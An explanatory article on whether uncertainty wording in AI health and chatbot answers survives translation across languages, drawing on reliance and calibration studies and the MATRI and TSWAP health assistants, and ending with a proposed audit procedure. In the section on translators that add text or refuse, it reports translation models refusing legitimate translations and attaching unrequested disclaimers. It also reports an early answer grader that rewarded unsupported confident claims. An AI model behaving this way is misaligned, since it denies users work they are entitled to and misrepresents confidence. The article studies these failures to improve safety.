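A chatbot that follows each language's habits will sound natural, but how much it hedges will depend partly on the language and not just on the evidence. If two patients with the same fever asked it the same question, it could answer "this may be viral" in Japanese and "this is definitely viral" in Mandarin.

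### What bilingual readers did with the answers

Japanese readers see more hedges, so they might seem better protected. Rathi and colleagues tested whether they are, using a method that Zhou and colleagues had used only in English and only with people in the United States. Rathi's team recruited 45 bilingual people with advanced proficiency for each of French, German and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few hedges in it.

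Each participant saw the openings of AI answers to 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, and chose whether to use each answer or look it up. Because the same people read both languages, one nationality liking AI more can't explain a difference between the languages.

Participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, apparently because they treated the Japanese hedges as weaker warnings. This makes sense if Japanese speakers hedge even when they are fairly sure, because a reader then learns less from each hedge. French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones.

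But participants also relied more on moderate and strong phrases in Japanese, so the effect wasn't specific to hedges. They may have found any statement of confidence in Japanese reassuring. Either way, a hedge that would make someone check an English answer is less likely to make them check a Japanese one.

The researchers combined the two halves of the study by multiplying how often people relied on strongly worded answers by how often GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong.

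| Language | People relied on a strongly worded answer | The answer was wrong | Relied on and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

The Japanese figure is nearly 1.6 times the English one. This is an estimate, because nobody in the experiment relied on GPT-4o's exam answers, and people may treat geography trivia differently from an exam question or a fever. It is also a risk per strongly worded answer. It leaves out how often GPT-4o used boosters in each language and how often people relied on wrong hedged answers, so it can't show which language was riskiest overall.

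### Why a range describes a hedge better than a number

In a study that appeared in November 2026, Terranova and colleagues asked people directly how likely a phrase made an answer sound, whereas reliance shows only what people do after reading it. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 560 phrases, 80 in each of seven languages (the five above plus Italian and Hindi). The phrases were answers to exam questions, written at four levels of certainty from lowest to high. Ten native speakers per language used two sliders for each phrase to mark the lowest and highest chance of being right that the AI seemed to give its answer.

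To see why two sliders are better than one, suppose ten patients read "I guess it's viral". Five take it to mean a 20–40% chance of a virus, and the other five 60–80%, so the average is 50%. All ten place a second phrase, "it could go either way", between 45% and 55%, so its average is also 50%.

A list with one number per phrase would treat "it could go either way" and "I guess it's viral" as equivalent, and a translator using the list could swap them. But suppose each of the ten patients will see a doctor unless they think a virus is at least 60% likely. All ten would go after hearing "it could go either way", while five would stay at home after hearing "I guess it's viral".

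Terranova and colleagues turned the readers' ranges into a distribution, a curve showing how much weight a phrase gives to each probability from 0 to 1. They used the Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β, and whose average is α/(α + β). If reader i gave a range from lᵢ to uᵢ, the share of the curve inside that range is F(uᵢ) − F(lᵢ), where F(x) is the share of the curve below x. The researchers chose the α and β that made this sum as large as possible:

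Σ log[F(uᵢ) − F(lᵢ)]

The resulting curve fits inside the readers' ranges as well as possible. It is tall and thin for a phrase that everyone reads narrowly, and wide for a vague or disputed one.

A Beta distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't represent every kind of disagreement. For the ten patients who read "I guess it's viral", the best fit is a single broad hump that peaks at 50%, which is outside every patient's range. A translator could tell from the hump's width that the phrase was unreliable, but would need the original ranges to see that the patients had split into two groups.

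Readers' confidence ranges fell into separate groups for 25% of the Japanese phrases, 14% of the English ones and 1% of the Chinese ones. For three English phrases, including "I guess d.", at least two readers gave ranges separate from everyone else's. Some of the Japanese disagreements involved double hedges, such as one that means "I really don't have confidence, but I'll go with B for now". Some readers apparently took these as close to zero confidence and others as low to moderate.

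Medical vocabulary is just as variable within English. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies, found that the average reading of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, and that of "common" from 34% to 71%. A translator looking for an exact equivalent of "common" therefore has no single value to match.

### How readers of seven languages differed

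Averaged over all 80 phrases, readers' ranges were lowest in Japanese (34–60%) and highest in Italian (47–69%), with English in between (39–61%). The languages differed most at the ends of the scale and least for phrases of moderate certainty.

Italian and Hindi readers gave low-certainty phrases higher values than other readers did, most clearly for the weakest phrases. This pattern doesn't hold one level up, where the paper's table places English and German readers above Italian and Hindi readers. Japanese readers more consistently gave high-certainty phrases lower values than readers of any of the other six languages did.

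These differences may come partly from the phrases, not just the readers. GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases separately for each language, so the Japanese "high certainty" phrases are not translations of the English ones. If the model wrote milder boosters in Japanese, as Japanese style would encourage, readers could have judged them quite accurately. Researchers would need phrases matched across languages to separate the two explanations, but such phrases are hard to match, which is the problem under study.

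The checks on readers' attention may also have hidden some differences. The researchers excluded anyone who put the top of the range for a low-certainty phrase above 60%, or the bottom of the range for a high-certainty phrase below 40%. This rule removes careless readers, but also anyone who honestly reads a weak hedge as fairly confident. It excluded three of the ten Hindi readers, more than for any other language, and Hindi was one of the two languages with unusually high values for weak phrases. The true gap could therefore be larger than the reported one.

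In Japanese, Rathi and colleagues found more reliance when they asked whether people would use the AI's answer, while Terranova and colleagues found lower perceived confidence when they asked how sure the AI sounded. These results can both be right, because someone may think an answer sounds only 70% sure and still use it, particularly if modest wording is normal. A translator who wants to preserve a hedge's effect has to decide whether to preserve how sure the answer sounds or how likely people are to use it.

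### Calibration by language

Terranova and colleagues also tested whether models' confidence matched their accuracy. They gave 1,000 exam questions per language to 23 open models, all much smaller than the leading commercial chatbots. They measured confidence in four ways: the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, how often it repeated the same answer in ten attempts, a percentage it stated, and a hedging phrase it wrote. A program estimated how readers would interpret each hedging phrase.

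The main score was expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 50% of them right. The gaps are 20 and 0 points, and the error is (60 × 20 + 40 × 0) ÷ 100 = 12 points. When a hedge covers a range, Terranova and colleagues split the answer among several groups according to the hedge's curve.

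Averaged over models and methods, English had the lowest calibration error, significantly lower than every other language except French. French had lower error than German, Italian, Japanese and Hindi, and Chinese had lower error than Italian and Japanese. Lower accuracy explained only part of the difference. Language still predicted calibration error after adjustment for accuracy, and predicted it strongly when models wrote hedges without examples to follow.

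Stated percentages were the worst calibrated of the four measures, worse than the hedges. The models favoured multiples of five, and sometimes gave less than 25% confidence to an answer chosen from four options, even though a random guess would be right 25% of the time. This counts against having a chatbot replace "probably" with a number to avoid translation problems.

Larger models did better in the study, so the leading chatbots of December 2026 may well be better calibrated than the ones tested. But the gap between languages persisted in recent open models. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 top-ranked decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. On average, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower in 13 other languages than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points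 lower.

That small difference can matter when a system acts on the confidence figure. Suppose a hospital lets a model sort patients' messages when its confidence is above some threshold, and sends the rest to a nurse. For the models that Du and colleagues tested, a threshold that allowed 5% errors in English allowed 10% in Tamil. A stricter threshold for Tamil restored the 5% rate, but the models could then handle only 60% of the questions alone, compared with 85% in English. Du and colleagues also used 500 test questions per language to rescale the confidence figures, which reduced the overall calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9%.

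In all 23 comparisons by Du and colleagues, models answered questions translated by a language model more accurately than questions translated by a person. A developer who tests a chatbot only on machine-translated questions could therefore overestimate how well it will answer questions that patients write themselves.

### Keep the wording or keep the effect

Equivalent hedges can convey different levels of confidence to readers of different languages. A translator must then choose between the hedge's closest literal equivalent and wording that leaves the new reader as confident as the original reader was.

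Translators faced this choice long before chatbots. In *Toward a Science of Translating*, the linguist Eugene Nida (1964) called the two aims formal and dynamic equivalence, and preferred the second. His example, reprinted by the website Bible Research, is the New Testament instruction to greet one another with a "holy kiss". A formal translation keeps the kiss and explains it in a footnote, while J.B. Phillips's version has "a hearty handshake all around".

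Court interpreting offers a good argument for translating hedges at their literal strength. *On Verbatim* (Estrada, 2026) explains that American court interpreters must keep a witness's hedges and hesitations because these affect how credible the witness seems. If a witness said "I think he had a knife" and the interpreter left out "I think" because people hedge a lot in that language, the jury would hear the interpreter's guess about what the witness meant as if it were testimony. The same applies to a patient who says she has possibly taken six tablets. A translator who routinely removes hedges because some are habitual will also remove those that express real doubt.

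A literal translation is also easier to check, because a reviewer can compare the two texts and see whether "I think" is still there. If the translation uses a different phrase, the reviewer needs evidence of how readers understand it to judge whether it has the same effect.

However, Estrada does not recommend translating word for word. In a murder trial, a witness said that the victim *estaba agonizando*, and the interpreter said "she was agonizing". The Spanish simply means "she was dying". The literal version could have suggested a tortured death and made the crime look worse. So even in court, interpreters have to choose words that listeners will understand correctly.

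The main argument for preserving a hedge's effect is that patients act on what they understand. A hedge fails if its translation conveys a different probability, as happened with the Chinese versions of the climate panel's phrases. Even people who know both languages can disagree about which phrases are equivalent. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, German raters classed *es ist wahrscheinlich* as weak, while English raters classed "it is likely" as moderate. A dictionary would not show this difference, though the raters agreed with each other only modestly, so a single difference proves little.

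Hedges can also express politeness. Endo and Hotta (2024), in *Reanalyzing the "to omou" 'I think' Construction*, studied 200 hours of everyday Japanese conversation and found that speakers often put a softening particle before *to omou* ("I think"), as in a sentence meaning "I think it would be better if you decide that." *Hedging praise in English and Japanese book reviews* found that Japanese reviewers hedged their praise more often, and suggests that politeness norms may be one reason. If a Japanese doctor used the same softened form to tell a patient to come back, a literal English translation could make the visit sound optional.

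The poet Matthew Arnold argued that no translator can aim to reproduce the *Iliad*'s effect on its first audience, because nobody can tell what that effect was. This classic objection to translating for effect is weaker for a chatbot, because researchers can ask its readers how an answer affects them. But responses from seven to ten readers per language, who often disagree, are weak evidence for changing what a doctor or a model wrote.

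The effect depends on the reader as well as the language. *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions* (2003) compared how American and German-speaking accountants understood the uncertainty terms in international accounting standards. Some of the German speakers read the terms in German and others in English. Translation explained some of the differences, but the readers' language and culture explained more. A translator aiming for equal effect would therefore have to adjust the wording for the audience, even where the translation was sound.

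Human translators seem to compromise between the hedging habits of the two languages. Kranich found that German translations of English popular science contained fewer hedges than the English originals but more than articles first written in German. A language model could do the same, but it would need to know how people read each phrase. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 agreed with people about some English probability words but not all, and that its estimates also diverged in Chinese contexts. Newer models may do better, but a prompt requesting "the same effect" works only if the model has this knowledge.

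### One Japanese sentence in English

Suppose a Japanese chatbot tells a patient with a fever *uirusu-sei da to omoimasu*, literally "I think it's viral", and an English-speaking relative needs to read the reply. The percentages below are invented.

| Text | Confidence the reader takes from it |
|---|---|
| The Japanese original | 70% |
| "I think it's viral" | 50% |
| "It's probably viral" | 70% |

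Translating the phrase as "I think it's viral" keeps the literal hedge but leaves the relative less confident than the patient. "It's probably viral" would leave them equally confident, but it replaces a personal opinion with a more impersonal judgement. Even the choice between "I think" and "I believe" could matter. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, Japanese raters classed *da to omou*, the plain form of the chatbot's phrase, as weak, while English raters classed "I believe it is" as moderate.

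Suppose tests show that the chatbot is right 60% of the time when it uses this Japanese phrase. The literal translation then leaves the relative underconfident by 10 points, while the translation with the same effect leaves the relative overconfident by 10 points, like the patient. The best-calibrated translation would be an English phrase that readers take to mean 60%, though it would match neither the wording nor the effect of the Japanese.

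A translator working on someone else's advice usually doesn't know that accuracy figure and shouldn't quietly correct the adviser. The evidence about readers is also too uncertain to justify much adjustment. Rathi and colleagues found greater reliance in Japanese, which fits the invented percentages, but Japanese readers in the later study gave lower values to confident phrases, which suggests the opposite. For a hedge about a fact, it is safer to keep "I think" unless there is good evidence that readers misunderstand it. A softened instruction is different because the translator can often tell from context that the doctor wants the patient to come back, and can ask if it isn't clear.

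A chatbot that writes its own answer in each language has no original wording to preserve. Its developer can measure how often the answers are right, test what range of probabilities local readers take each available phrase to mean, and choose the phrase whose range best fits the measured accuracy. The Japanese and English answers might then use hedges that are not dictionary translations of each other.

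## Health assistants with translation inside the system

A health assistant can reply in a patient's own language and still translate her question internally, where she can't see it. Two systems described in 2026 do this. MATRI, which answers questions about pregnancy and newborns in India, translates the question into English for some of its checks. TSWAP, a wellness adviser in Thailand, translates questions into Thai to search its documents. Neither paper reports tracking hedges through these steps, so the messages and lost qualifiers below are invented examples unless attributed to a source.

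### MATRI: an English copy for triage

*MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a health assistant of the same name that runs on WhatsApp in English, Hindi and Assamese. The assistant uses Indian guidelines to answer routine questions and tells users with worrying symptoms to get care immediately or the same day. It doesn't diagnose or prescribe.

Suppose a pregnant woman writes in Hindi that she has "a little bleeding, maybe since this morning". The system first uses rules to search her original message for phrases such as "heavy bleeding". The published examples of these phrases are in English, so a Hindi message may depend more on the next check, which uses the English translation. This check scores how similar the translation is in meaning to 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. The system sends her an emergency message written by experts if the score is 0.50 or above, and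 advises care the same day if it is between 0.30 and 0.50.

If the translation drops "a little" and "maybe", the score might rise from 0.45 to 0.55, and she would be sent to emergency care unnecessarily. It would be more dangerous if the translation reduced "a lot of bleeding" to "bleeding", because the score could then fall below a threshold. MATRI's designers chose to risk false alarms rather than miss emergencies, but that policy can't recover words the translation has dropped.

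Even without translation, a hedge could keep the rules from detecting an emergency. The rules ignore an emergency phrase if a word such as "not" or "no" appears in the 50 characters before it, so "no heavy bleeding" doesn't raise an alarm. As described, they would also ignore "I'm not sure, but I think it's heavy bleeding", although a later check might catch it.

If a question passes triage, the system searches the guidelines using the question in its original language. A second program then ranks the results using the English copy, and only the top seven passages reach the language model. Suppose a woman asks whether to keep taking iron tablets "if they make me vomit". If the English copy loses that condition, a passage about side effects could drop out of the top seven. The model would still receive her full question in Hindi, but it might have only general advice to draw on. The model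 could also drop a condition such as "only if prescribed" when it turns the guidelines into a Hindi answer.

The model must label the urgency of each case before it answers, and the system can then replace the answer with an emergency message. Because the model reads the original question, this check can detect symptoms that the English translation distorted. In tests, the system made 160 of its 263 decisions to escalate at this step. Because the check concerns urgency, it wouldn't detect a missing "only if prescribed" in a routine answer.

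The instruction for making the English copy is just "Translate this query to English", with no request to keep doubt, amounts or conditions.

### What the MATRI tests covered

Maternal health experts assigned an urgency level to each of 150 patient profiles, and the researchers tested messages based on those profiles in all three languages.

| Language | Escalated, of cases needing care | Immediate emergencies missed | Correct urgency level, all cases |
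|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.1% | 0 of 45 | 68.7% |
| Hindi | 88.9% | 1 of 45 | 66.0% |
| Assamese | 85.6% | 3 of 45 | 64.7% |

The gap in escalation between English and Assamese is five of 90 cases, which could be chance. Even if it is real, the test can't distinguish translation errors from a model's weaker ability in Assamese. Jha and colleagues don't report how many messages contained hedges.

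The researchers tested the effect of translating before the search on 781 real questions. Another language model graded the answers from 1 (best) to 3. Translating first worsened the average grade for correctness from 1.60 to 1.65 and for flagging emergencies from 1.24 to 1.28, but the retrieved passages supported the answers better. The researchers kept the original language for the search partly because translation can distort how severe a symptom sounds. The small differences are consistent with that concern, but one can't tell from them which words changed.

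An early version of the grader penalised answers that admitted uncertainty and rewarded fluent but unsupported claims. A developer who relied on such a grader could choose the system that drops the most hedges. Giving the grader the retrieved passages made it agree better with experts.

The test also showed that a Hindi speaker could correctly trigger an emergency warning and be unable to read it, because the expert-written messages were at first only in English. The researchers concluded that the deployed system needed local versions of these messages.

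Since February 2026, a randomised trial on WhatsApp has compared MATRI with an older question-answering system. Over 14 days, users assigned to MATRI sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages as those assigned to the older system. Message counts measure use and don't show whether users understood the warnings.

### Does translation change triage?

The closest outside evidence suggests that translating into English does limited harm and sometimes helps. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested how well models sorted real WhatsApp messages about maternal and newborn health in India into emergencies, non-emergencies and those with too little information. When GPT-4o translated messages written in Indian scripts into English, its own triage score fell from 78.5 to 77.9 out of 100, and the score of Qwen3, an open model, fell from 78.2 to 75.1.

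But 83% of the Hindi messages in the sample were written in Roman letters. Across all the languages, translating romanised messages into English raised GPT-4o's score from 75.9 to 78.9. Converting them to their native script raised it further, to 80.1, perhaps because this preserves more of the clinical detail. A developer could therefore try conversion before translation.

*LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) reports larger shifts. A translation system translated 100 English disaster scenarios into 29 languages, and Llama 3.2, a small model, rated their urgency. The model rated a major gas leak "Critical" in English, "Low" in Marathi and "Not Urgent" in Amharic. The few human raters, who covered four languages, were much more consistent.

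Translation errors don't explain all of these shifts. The Marathi version still says that teams must go urgently, so the model probably misjudged a sound translation. But the Chinese version, which the model rated "Medium", mistranslates "major gas leak" as something like "atmosphere leak".

Hedges alone can also affect a model's recommendation. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added words such as "maybe" and "a bit" to English patient messages. On unaltered cases, GPT-4o was slightly better than physicians at judging whether a patient needed an in-person visit. On the hedged messages, it was right 81.6% of the time and physicians 90.7%. The hedged messages came from only two of the four collections of cases, so the wording may not explain all of GPT-4o's decline. Still, if adding hedges can change a model's recommendation, removing them in translation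 could change it too.

### TSWAP: questions translated into Thai

TSWAP, launched in June 2026, advises on Thai herbs, spas and wellness travel in Thai, English, Chinese, Japanese, Malay, Russian, Korean and Hindi. One general language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, both translates the questions and writes the answers (Ukosaramig and Viriyayudhakorn, 2026, *TSWAP*).

Suppose a tourist asks in Hindi whether a Thai herb would help her nausea, and adds that she may be pregnant. The model translates her question into Thai, a search returns three passages, and the model answers in Hindi. She could lose a warning at any of these steps:

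| Step | Qualifier lost | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the question into Thai | "I may be pregnant" | The search finds the herb's benefits but not its warning for pregnant women. |
| Retrieving parts of the herb's entry | A warning stored in a separate passage | The model sees the benefits without the warning. |
| Writing the Hindi answer from Thai text | "Only if prescribed" | The tourist thinks she can take the herb without asking anyone. |

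The system has some protection against these errors. The model still has the original question, so it can respond to the possible pregnancy even if the search missed it. Its instructions forbid it to prescribe or give drug doses, and require it to refer pregnant women, among others, to a professional. Each herb's entry has a field for contraindications, the circumstances in which someone shouldn't use the herb. But no separate program checks the finished answer for safety.

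Ukosaramig and Viriyayudhakorn found that a compressed version of the model corrupted Thai vowels and tone marks. The Thai words for "not" (ไม่) and "wood" (ไม้) differ only in their tone mark, so corrupting that mark could remove a negation. The system checks its finished output for damaged Thai, but it does so largely by measuring the ratio of marks to consonants, which would not change if one mark replaced another.

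The tests hardly measure these risks. The search test skipped translation because all 50 questions were in Thai. The right document was among the top five results for 44 of the questions, but for only about three in four of those about herbs. The live system forwards only three results.

In a later round of manual tests, TSWAP passed 13 of 14 multilingual cases and 19 of 21 safety cases. It had already passed all of these cases once, so the figures measure consistency rather than the original pass rate. The multilingual cases also average fewer than two per language. In a separate trial, 120 tourists, wellness providers and tourism operators rated the accuracy of the herbal information at 90.2%, but experts did not grade the answers. The paper states that it has no results on answer quality by language, so nobody has shown that the caveat "only if prescribed" reaches readers in all eight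 languages.

### Translators that add text or refuse

A language model asked to translate may also add words that are not in the source. Vasileva and Sim (2026) studied this at Language Weaver, a machine translation company, in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*. Some additions were obvious, such as "Certainly!" before the translation or an apology for not translating a swear word. Others were only a word or two and fitted the context. An English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" gained the words "North Korea's" in Dutch, and a sea view became "breathtaking" in Italian.

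Some additions help the reader, as when one model translated the British abbreviation "A&E" as *pronto soccorso*, the ordinary Italian term for an emergency department. With a similar translation of "PCP", the Albanian patients in the discharge study would have known which doctor to see.

Vasileva and Sim tested a program that matches words between the original and its translation and flags any run of two or more translated words without a counterpart. In 197 Italian translations, it found 17 of 22 small additions but raised 59 false alarms. Only three of the false alarms were strictly helpful expansions like the one for "A&E". The five additions it missed involved single words, so it could easily miss an added "probably" or "only". They also found that LaBSE, the similarity score that Anyaegbuna and colleagues used on medical leaflets, was inadequate for detecting small additions.

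Some models also add warnings about the text they translate. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, had five open models translate passages from Swiss criminal rulings. Gemma 4 attached disclaimers to 26.5% of its translations, and to 41.2% of those into English. Qwen3 added none. Llama 3.3 refused 13.6% of requests to translate into French but only 1.9% of those into German. The researchers chose the most disturbing passages, mostly about sexual offences, so these rates don't apply to routine medical text.

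They may be more relevant to MATRI's triage, which has to recognise suicidal thoughts and domestic violence. If the model translating into English replied "I can't help with this" instead, the program that compares symptoms would find none. The MATRI paper reports no such failure, but *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a similar one in building a safety dataset. A model refused in Swahili, and an English keyword check accepted the refusal as a translation.

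Current models rarely refuse to answer medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), which covers nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Models could refuse more often when translating, because they may react to words they have to reproduce. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), telling Llama 3.1 8B to preserve features such as profanity raised its refusals to as much as 8% on some collections of online posts. Training a model specifically for translation seems to help, since it reduced refusals in every language tested in *Translate, then Detect* (2025).

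There is less evidence that models soften what they translate. The GDELT Project's *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*, an undated account of translating world news, describes models changing the tone of political texts and inserting comments without marking them as notes, but it gives no counts of either.

### When an added caution helps

A strict ban on additions would have drawbacks. Hospital policies can limit human interpreters to verbatim translation (Huang, Saha and colleagues, 2025, *Designing Beyond Language*), and this can leave misunderstandings unresolved. If a doctor writes "Tylenol" for a patient from a country where people know the drug as paracetamol, a note giving the other name could prevent a double dose.

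Words that a translator adds to be helpful can misrepresent the source when the reader can't tell who added them. Suppose a doctor writes "take one tablet tonight" and the translation adds "after consulting your doctor". The patient will assume that the doctor wanted to talk again first, and may skip tonight's dose. Similarly, a translator that adds "urgent" to a patient's message could trigger an alarm she didn't intend.

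An assistant that writes its own answer is freer to add or move cautions than one that translates someone else's text. Ukosaramig and Viriyayudhakorn tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions from TSWAP's tests, with and without a version of TSWAP's safety instructions. With the instructions, 22 of 23 answers about herbs and wellness referred the user to a professional, compared with 14 without them. In an emergency answer, the instructions moved Thailand's emergency number from more than halfway through a long explanation to the middle of a short reply. Such cautions would mislead only if the assistant attributed them to a leaflet that didn't contain them.

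Models now rarely add medical disclaimers unprompted. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), the share of answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. A developer who wants a caution therefore has to ask for it, preferably when the model writes the answer rather than during translation.

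*Prompting LLMs* (2025) found that ending the prompt with "output translation only" was highly effective at stopping the model from adding explanations. The instruction would also suppress a useful note about a drug's name. A system could instead request the translation and any notes in separate fields, use only the translation for triage and search, and show the reader the notes, labelled as translator's notes.

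## How to audit whether uncertainty survives translation

Nobody appears to have published an audit that follows hedges, dose limits and warnings from real advice, through the translation system in use, to the people who read the result. Researchers have tested most of the parts such an audit would need, so a hospital or chatbot developer could assemble one. The procedure proposed below combines parts that nobody has tested together. Some come from medical translation studies, which counted harmful errors rather than hedges. Others come from work on English rewriting, on confidence phrases in seven languages and on manuals for farm machinery.

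A good score on a multilingual medical benchmark doesn't show that uncertainty survives translation, because a model can answer a question correctly even if the translation dropped the word "probably". *HealMed* mainly measures whether models answer medical questions well, and it acknowledges that its criteria may not capture "preservation of medically relevant nuance".

### The procedure

An auditor would work through these steps for each language:

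1. Draw a random sample of advice that real users received, typos and abbreviations included, and skip texts that repeat the same template.
2. Have two people mark every qualifier in each text and label it as a hedge, a condition, a warning or a dose limit.
3. Translate the texts through the deployed system, with the prompt and settings that patients get. If a language model does the translating, run each text several times, because its translations can vary.
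4. Commission professional translations of the same texts.
5. Give both versions to bilingual raters without telling them which is which. For each marked qualifier, the raters record whether the translation kept it, dropped it, weakened or strengthened the claim, reversed the meaning, or attached the qualifier to the wrong part. They also note any qualifier that the translation added.
6. Ask native speakers who see only a translation how confident each hedged claim sounds, and ask readers of the original the same question.
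7. Report the results for hedges separately from those for doses and warnings.

People should do the marking because word lists are incomplete. When Terranova and colleagues compared their English confidence phrases with a standard list of hedges, only 67.5% contained a word from it. Some of the others expressed high confidence, so not all of them were hedges the list had missed. A list of hedges also omits most conditions, such as "until you talk to your kidney doctor".

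The Seattle study offers a tested way to prepare the raters. Martos and colleagues had two translators per language score six sets of instructions, compare their results and settle their differences before dividing up the rest. The translators saw the whole English document for context, and never scored the machine and professional versions of a text back to back. Wu and colleagues also kept their translators unaware of the study's purpose, but the raters in this audit have to know that they are looking for qualifiers. They will probably notice more than a hospital's usual reviewer would, so the audit can't show what routine review would catch.

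Blind comparison is feasible even in a small language. For *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), two health professionals who are native speakers of Tetun, a language of East Timor, rated human and model translations without knowing which was which. They rated medical accuracy and fluency, but not whether the translations kept the original's level of certainty.

The professional translations show how many qualifiers a careful human loses when translating the same text. They also help explain differences between readers in step 6. If Japanese readers find a machine translation less confident than English readers find the original, the cause could be the translation or how Japanese readers interpret hedges in general. If the same Japanese readers also judge a professional translation, their general habits affect both judgments, so most of the difference between the two comes from the translations.

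Step 6 needs readers other than the bilingual raters, who have seen the original and know how sure it sounded. They can mark a range for each phrase, as in the study by Terranova and colleagues, but that study had only seven to ten usable readers per language. Suppose the midpoints of readers' ranges for one phrase have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With ten readers, the average is uncertain by about 12 points either way, and with 40 readers by about six. Ten readers may be enough for an average over hundreds of claims, but not to judge a single translated phrase.

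### A worked example of certainty shifts

Suppose the audit covers 100 claims that a chatbot hedged with "probably". Readers of the original take the word to mean a 70% chance of being correct, and 70 of the claims are correct, so the calibration error is zero.

The translation drops 40 of the 100 hedges, at the same rate from right and wrong claims, so 28 of the 40 claims that lose their hedges (70%) are right. Readers take these 40 claims as 95% certain, so their confidence exceeds accuracy by 25 points. Confidence still matches accuracy for the other 60 claims. The calibration error therefore rises from 0 to 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, even though the translation changes none of the diagnoses.

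Now suppose the translation keeps a hedge in every claim but makes 20 claims sound 90% certain and another 20 sound 50% certain, again evenly across right and wrong claims. The average shift is zero because the increases and decreases cancel out. But confidence is 20 points too high for the first 20 claims and 20 points too low for the other 20, so the calibration error is (0.2 × 0.20) + (0.2 × 0.20) = 0.08.

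| | Every hedge kept | 40 hedges dropped | 20 claims strengthened, 20 weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift, counting decreases as negative | 0 | +10 points | 0 |
| Average size of shift, ignoring direction | 0 | 10 points | 8 points |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

An audit has to report both the average shift and the total change. An auditor who looked only at the average would pass the translation with mixed errors, although its calibration is nearly as bad as that of the translation that drops hedges. The total alone doesn't show the developer whether the system exaggerates or is merely inconsistent. In the English rewrites in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, an instruction to preserve certainty likewise roughly balanced the increases and decreases but left many of both.

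Grouping claims too broadly can also hide an error. If all the claims between 50% and 100% go into one group, the mixed translation's average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the measured calibration error is zero. Groups ten points wide separate the three levels of confidence.

The auditor can calculate calibration error only for claims with a known outcome, such as diagnoses that later tests confirm or rule out. For a remark such as "the rash should fade", the auditor can usually report only whether the translation sounds more or less certain than the original, and by how much.

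### Doses and warnings need a count of failures

Auditors can average the results for hedges, because a small shift in certainty affects many readers a little. But an average can hide a single reversed instruction to stop a medicine, so for doses and warnings they should count the failures and estimate how many more the sample could have missed.

Suppose the raters check 300 dose instructions and warnings and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is:

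p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If raters find no failures in 300 translated instructions, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. For a hospital that sends out 10,000 such instructions a year, that would mean about 100 failures. When a sample has no failures, the auditor can estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of cases. A sample of 100 gives a limit of about 3%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. If the raters find one failure in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

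By this measure, the published studies are small. Reviewers found nothing unsafe in 100 Spanish instructions translated by Claude Sonnet 3.5, but they could not rule out a problem in 3% of such instructions. Martos and colleagues chose their 148 sections so that they could detect a difference of 0.2 in average scores on a five-point scale. That sample is a reasonable size for comparing averages, but finding no harmful errors in it would not have ruled out harmful errors in 2% of such sections.

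Repeated text makes a sample look larger than it is. If 300 warnings come from ten templates, the auditor has tested something closer to ten cases than 300. Hospitals face this problem in practice, since 27 of the 34 Seattle instructions came entirely from templates. An auditor can count each template once, or calculate the uncertainty in the results by resampling whole source texts instead of single sentences.

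Raters also miss errors. An auditor can estimate how many by secretly planting errors in some good translations, for example by removing "up to" from a dose. If the raters catch 18 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate is about 90%, and if they then find no errors in a sample of 300, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.1%. Someone who knows the language has to check the planted errors. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026), a study of translated manuals for farm machinery, planted errors in 24 languages and found that deleting a negation sometimes produced absurd instructions, such as one to transport people on the machine. In Czech and Slovenian, deleting *ne* ("not") could leave the sentence negative, because another word still meant "nobody" or "no".

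In addition to the random sample, the auditor should run a stress test on sentences known to cause translation errors, such as "hold the kidney medicine". The stress test will find more failures per hour of work, but its failure rate does not measure how often patients receive a bad translation, so the auditor should report the two results separately.

### Back-translation and rule checks

Bilingual raters can't read everything a busy system produces, so an auditor will want programs that flag suspicious translations. Oksanen's study is the closest test of such programs on qualifiers. It covered 5,332 planted errors, including changed numbers and units, removed negations, removed conditions, and obligations weakened from "must" to "should" or "may". These resemble errors in dose limits and warnings, but they were artificial, and the study did not include hedges about facts.

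A simple rule that compared numbers and units in the source and the translation caught every change to them. It flagged only 0.8% of unaltered translations but 38% of harmless edits, such as a different thousands separator. Any hospital could run such a rule on every dose. It would miss a lost "up to", a missing drug name or a reversal of "hold the kidney medicine" (stop taking it), because the numbers stay the same.

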